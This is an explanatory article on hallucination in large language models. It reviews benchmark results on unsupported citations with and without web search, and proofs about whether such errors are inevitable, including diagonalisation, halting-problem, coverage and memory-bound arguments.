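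The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators 97.0 per cent of the time about whether the source was real, but only 87.9 per cent of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time on that second question. A drop from 84 to 30 per cent is far too large to come from the judge's mistakes, but a difference of a few points between models might.

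### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately for the research questions. The last row of the table is the overall hallucination rate minus the share of claims with a bad reference.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrongly described | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
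| Content not supported | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Real source, unsupported claim | about 45% | about 23% | about 47% | about 46% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus's content errors fell much less than its reference errors, which is true only relative to their starting levels. Content errors fell by 54 percentage points and reference errors by 32. But many of the content errors disappeared because the sources became real, since a claim with an invented source will nearly always fail the content check too.

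In the last row, which removes this overlap, the two models differ sharply. Search halved the share of Opus's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. GPT-5.2 stopped inventing papers when it could search, but its share of claims with this error hardly changed. A user who checks only that a citation exists would therefore miss nearly all of GPT-5.2's remaining errors.

The search tool is part of the cause. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the tested models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. A model may therefore have only a paper's title and a short extract, and fill in the detailed findings from memory or by guessing. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open and summarise. Some of Opus's lead may therefore come from choosing easier sources rather than from reading more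 carefully.

### Obscure facts and errors that return

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions to find out when models guess and when they abstain. Some were about real but little-known items, such as works in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others had the same wording but were about artworks and papers the researchers had made up. The models tended to abstain on the made-up items and give false answers about the obscure real ones.

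An obscure real title may appear a few times in the training data, while a made-up one doesn't appear at all. Fan and colleagues suggest that those few appearances are enough to encourage a guess but not to support a correct answer. Anthropic found something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could switch off the default refusal even if the model didn't know the answer. A test made only of invented names will therefore make models look more cautious than they are. Search should help most with obscure real items, because the answer exists somewhere, but the model has to respond to a hunch by searching instead of guessing.

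In longer conversations, a model's earlier mistakes can also become part of its input. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier errors. The repeated references are good evidence of this, but follow-up questions also often ask for finer detail, which may explain part of the rise. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because users moved from a broad request to fixing one function. Starting a new conversation removes the old errors from the context, though the model may make them again.

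### How a search can still end in a false answer

A model with web search may still answer without using it. In HalluHard the search tools ran on their default settings, which normally leave the model to decide when to search, so a confident wrong answer may go unchecked. Yona and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty should determine when it searches and how much weight it gives the results, and they cite evidence that current systems often search unnecessarily. Forcing a search on every question would catch more confident errors, but it would be slower and would give the model more text to misread.

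The model may also find a poor source. A search about a point of law could return a decision that a higher court has since overruled, and a search about a common myth could return ten pages that repeat it. HalluHard mostly doesn't count such errors, because it tests whether a claim matches its source, not whether the source is right. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat failed retrieval and outdated information as separate problems. A chatbot's rate of false statements could therefore be higher than its HalluHard score.

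The model may also find a good source and misreport it, as GPT-5.2 often did. This should be the easiest of these failures to reduce, because the evidence is available and only has to be compared with the claim. HalluHard's judge does this by giving GPT-5-mini one claim at a time, along with up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages from the sources it has found. A developer could run a similar check before showing an answer to the user. The check would take extra time and, for some claims, several more searches. Based on the human comparison, it would still get roughly one content verdict in eight wrong.

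## Could a model be built that never makes such errors?

Reasoning, search and abstention all reduce false statements without eliminating them, and some researchers have published proofs that no method could. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, so each proof also assumes that the model must answer every question, cover every valid statement or store its facts in limited memory.

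### Correct answers chosen to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, meaning that a program can work out its output for any input in a finite time. They imagine a "formal world" in which every input s has exactly one correct output, f(s). A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong, however many correct examples it has seen.

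The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in rows and all possible questions in columns, then make the correct answer to each question differ from the answer on the diagonal. With two possible answers, A and B, the start of the list might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
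|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | B | A |
| Model 2 | A | A | B |
| Model 3 | B | B | B |
| Correct answer | B | B | A |

Each model is wrong on the question with its own number. If there is no limit on the possible answers, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of every model up to that number. For example, the correct answer to question 10 can differ from the answers of all the first ten models. Each model is then wrong on every question from its own number onwards, so it makes infinitely many errors.

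The argument applies to any single model and to any set of models that a program could list, which includes all current models. A model that checks its own answers is still a model, so self-checking can't remove every error.

But Xu and colleagues define the correct answers by looking at the models' outputs, and nothing in the proof connects those answers with questions that people ask. They argue that the result carries over to the real world because the formal world is part of it. This step is doubtful, because for any sum that a pocket calculator gets right, one can define a formal world in which its answer is wrong.

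Xu and colleagues' definition also treats abstaining as a failure, because "I don't know" differs from f(s), the correct output for the input s. They relax this in their discussion, where they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say their general theorem doesn't apply to a model with a search engine or database, because such a model can learn about f from something other than training examples.

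*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running. If a model that always answered yes or no made only finitely many mistakes, someone could put the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for all the others. The resulting program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. This argument is stronger than the diagonal one because the correct answers are facts about programs and don't depend on the model, but it still doesn't apply to a model that may reply "I don't know".

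### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Mohsin and colleagues conclude from such results that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". (Their own proof of infinitely many errors on computable questions has a slip. It picks models using the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so it contradicts each model on the list only once. The version by Xu and colleagues works.)

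The conclusion doesn't follow, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. A model that was wrong on every question longer than a million characters, and right on all others, would make infinitely many errors that almost no user would see. They prove that the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes, given a suitable algorithm, enough good training data and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be. They attribute frequent errors in practice to the data or the algorithm, not to the limits of computation.

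This theorem is little help to a developer. It assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so in the worst case the model has to see nearly every question people are likely to ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. People would type only a tiny share of them, but even that could be far too many to collect.

### Avoiding errors or covering everything

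In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a different task, in which a program is given valid strings from an unknown language and a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite, and has to produce new valid strings. The language can stand for all true statements, and anything outside it is a hallucination. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any such list, whichever language is the real one, some algorithm makes a finite number of mistakes and then produces only valid new strings. This surprised researchers, because work from the 1960s onwards had shown that a program usually can't identify which language the strings came from.

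In doing this, the algorithm leaves out much of the language. Suppose the valid strings are either all integers or only those from some unknown negative number upwards, and the examples so far go no lower than −40. A program can avoid errors by naming only larger and larger positive numbers, but it will leave out every negative number it hasn't seen. A program meant to produce every valid number must either include or exclude −41. Including it is an error if the minimum is −40, but excluding everything below −40 omits infinitely many valid numbers if there is no minimum. More examples can't show whether there is a minimum, because any finite set of them has a lowest number.

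Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this conflict is general. They call a model consistent if the chance that it can output anything invalid, or repeat a training example, falls to zero as the training set grows. A model has breadth if the chance that it can output every valid string it hasn't seen rises to one. For most collections of candidate languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can be consistent and also have breadth.

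Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that the program can achieve both for any countable collection if it receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the example above, learning that −41 is invalid would show that a minimum exists. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such information, though their result concerns unlimited feedback and gives no rate for a real chatbot.

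The theorem rules out only complete coverage, so it does not prove, as Yona and colleagues say it does, that pushing errors below a critical rate requires a drastic loss of diversity. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers half of the language in the long run while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half in this setting, because algorithms are not allowed to repeat the examples they receive.

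Allowing more errors doesn't always increase coverage either. Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a collection of languages for which a program can keep its errors finite in number, but can cover only a vanishing share of the language however many errors it is allowed. They also point out that a program can lower its error rate by repeating a correct output. If it outputs one correct string 95 times and five different wrong ones once each, its error rate is 5 per cent, but five of its six distinct outputs are wrong.

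Few people need a chatbot that can produce every true statement, so the limit on coverage matters less in practice than it may seem.

### A database and a calculator

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They counter broader claims of inevitability with a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, from a database and uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood if the database entries are correct.

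The reply is sound, but the program lacks nearly everything that makes a chatbot useful. It can't summarise a report, write a biography or answer a question worded in a way nobody anticipated. Someone also has to check the entries and update them when the facts change. A developer could add a component that interprets free wording, but it might match a question about one Michael Jordan to the entry for another. The example therefore proves that a program can avoid all errors by abstaining, but it doesn't show how much a useful assistant would have to withhold.

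### The memory cost of telling facts from non-facts

A database avoids errors by storing each entry exactly, which takes memory. A Bloom filter, a method from 1970, uses less memory to check whether an item is on a list. It keeps a compressed record that recognises every listed item but sometimes accepts one that isn't listed.

The minimum size of such a record follows from a counting argument. Suppose each possible state of the memory accepts a share ε of all conceivable items. A random list of n items falls entirely within that share with a probability of εⁿ. Covering all the possible lists therefore takes at least (1/ε)ⁿ different states, which require

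n × log₂(1/ε) bits

or log₂(1/ε) bits per item. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent needs about 6.6 bits per item, and a rate of 0.01 per cent needs about 13.3. Each extra bit halves the rate.

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat a model's factual knowledge as a list of this kind. The candidates for the list are plausible claims, such as "this person was born on 3 July", and the list contains only the facts in the training data. Guo and Li count every other claim as false, even if it is true. This makes the task easier than it is in reality, because a model with enough memory could accept everything on the list, abstain on the rest and never be marked wrong.

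Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone who is not on the list, and the model checks all 365 dates. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, the model has a 97 per cent chance of accepting at least one date. Lowering the rate to 0.01 per cent reduces that chance to about 4 per cent but doubles the memory the list needs.

A model can also reduce false positives by rejecting some facts it has stored. If it rejects a share a of the facts and accepts a share b of the non-facts, the minimum memory per fact is

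(1 − a) log₂((1 − a) / b) + a log₂(a / (1 − b))

With 6.6 bits per fact, rejecting a fifth of the facts lowers b from 1 per cent to about 0.17 per cent. Yona and colleagues simulated the same kind of trade-off for abstention. As the number of possible claims grows without limit, a model can bring b to zero only by rejecting every fact or using unlimited memory.

Guo and Li studied how a model with limited memory should score claims when its confidence is judged by a logarithmic penalty, like the one in pretraining. They proved that the most memory-efficient solution gives every fact the same high score and most non-facts a score of zero, but gives a share q of the non-facts the same score as the facts. No cut-off can therefore separate those non-facts from the facts, as it could if the model gave doubtful claims a middling score. The memory per fact is log₂(1/q) bits, so 6.6 bits again correspond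 to 1 per cent.

Guo and Li tested this by training tiny models to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. An exact list would need about 58 bits per string, but the models could store only about 2 bits per parameter, and the main one had one parameter per string. As predicted, the models scored some unlisted strings as high as listed ones, though the scores were spread out and did not form a single sharp peak. Putting more weight on recognising listed strings made the models accept many more unlisted ones. The models needed about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error levels. The excess was 14 to 22 per cent when Guo and Li fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on random identification numbers and real book numbers.

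### How closely do the assumptions fit a real model?

Limited memory is the least certain assumption. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 150 billion facts of 13.3 bits each, which seems ample. Guo and Li argue, however, that grammar, reasoning and other regular patterns use up most of this capacity. Experiments by Gu and colleagues with small models are consistent with this. Guo and Li also cite work by Pan and colleagues on 400,000 synthetic profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters correctly answered only about 40 per cent of questions on people who appeared four times in training.

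Nobody has measured how much memory a leading commercial model uses for arbitrary facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a shortage of memory probably explains few errors about those facts. It more plausibly explains errors about obscure court cases and references.

The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that false claims vastly outnumber them. References and case names fit these assumptions fairly well, but birthdays fit them only if users can ask about anyone. For a fixed list of people, a model can store each date exactly in log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits, so it need not make any errors. If users can ask about anyone, the model needs more storage because it must also remember which names are on the list.

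Another gap is that the theorem is about judging claims, while a chatbot writes them. A model may accept a false claim when asked about it and still never produce it. The limit applies only to facts stored in the model's parameters, so Guo and Li expect retrieval to help.

### Some errors, frequent errors and confident errors

These proofs support different claims, although people often cite them together as evidence that chatbots will always hallucinate. A model that has to answer every question must make some errors, for example on the halting problem, but a model that is free to abstain need not.

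A proof that errors must be frequent has to give a minimum error rate. The singleton bound gives one for base models that match their training text closely, and Guo and Li give one for a given amount of memory per fact. Neither result gives a rate for a finished chatbot.

Whether errors must be stated with confidence is a separate matter again, since a model can hedge, as Yona and colleagues propose. Guo and Li's theorem may seem to rule this out, but it fixes the share of non-facts that look like facts, not how high their common score is. If a test contains r false claims for every true one, the score with the lowest average penalty is

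1 / (1 + r × q)

If q is 1 per cent and there are as many true claims as false ones, that score is 99 per cent. If there are 100 false claims for every true one, the score is 50 per cent, and the model would express doubt about every claim it accepted, including the true ones. A shortage of memory can therefore leave a model unable to tell some falsehoods from facts, but the model can still express uncertainty about both.
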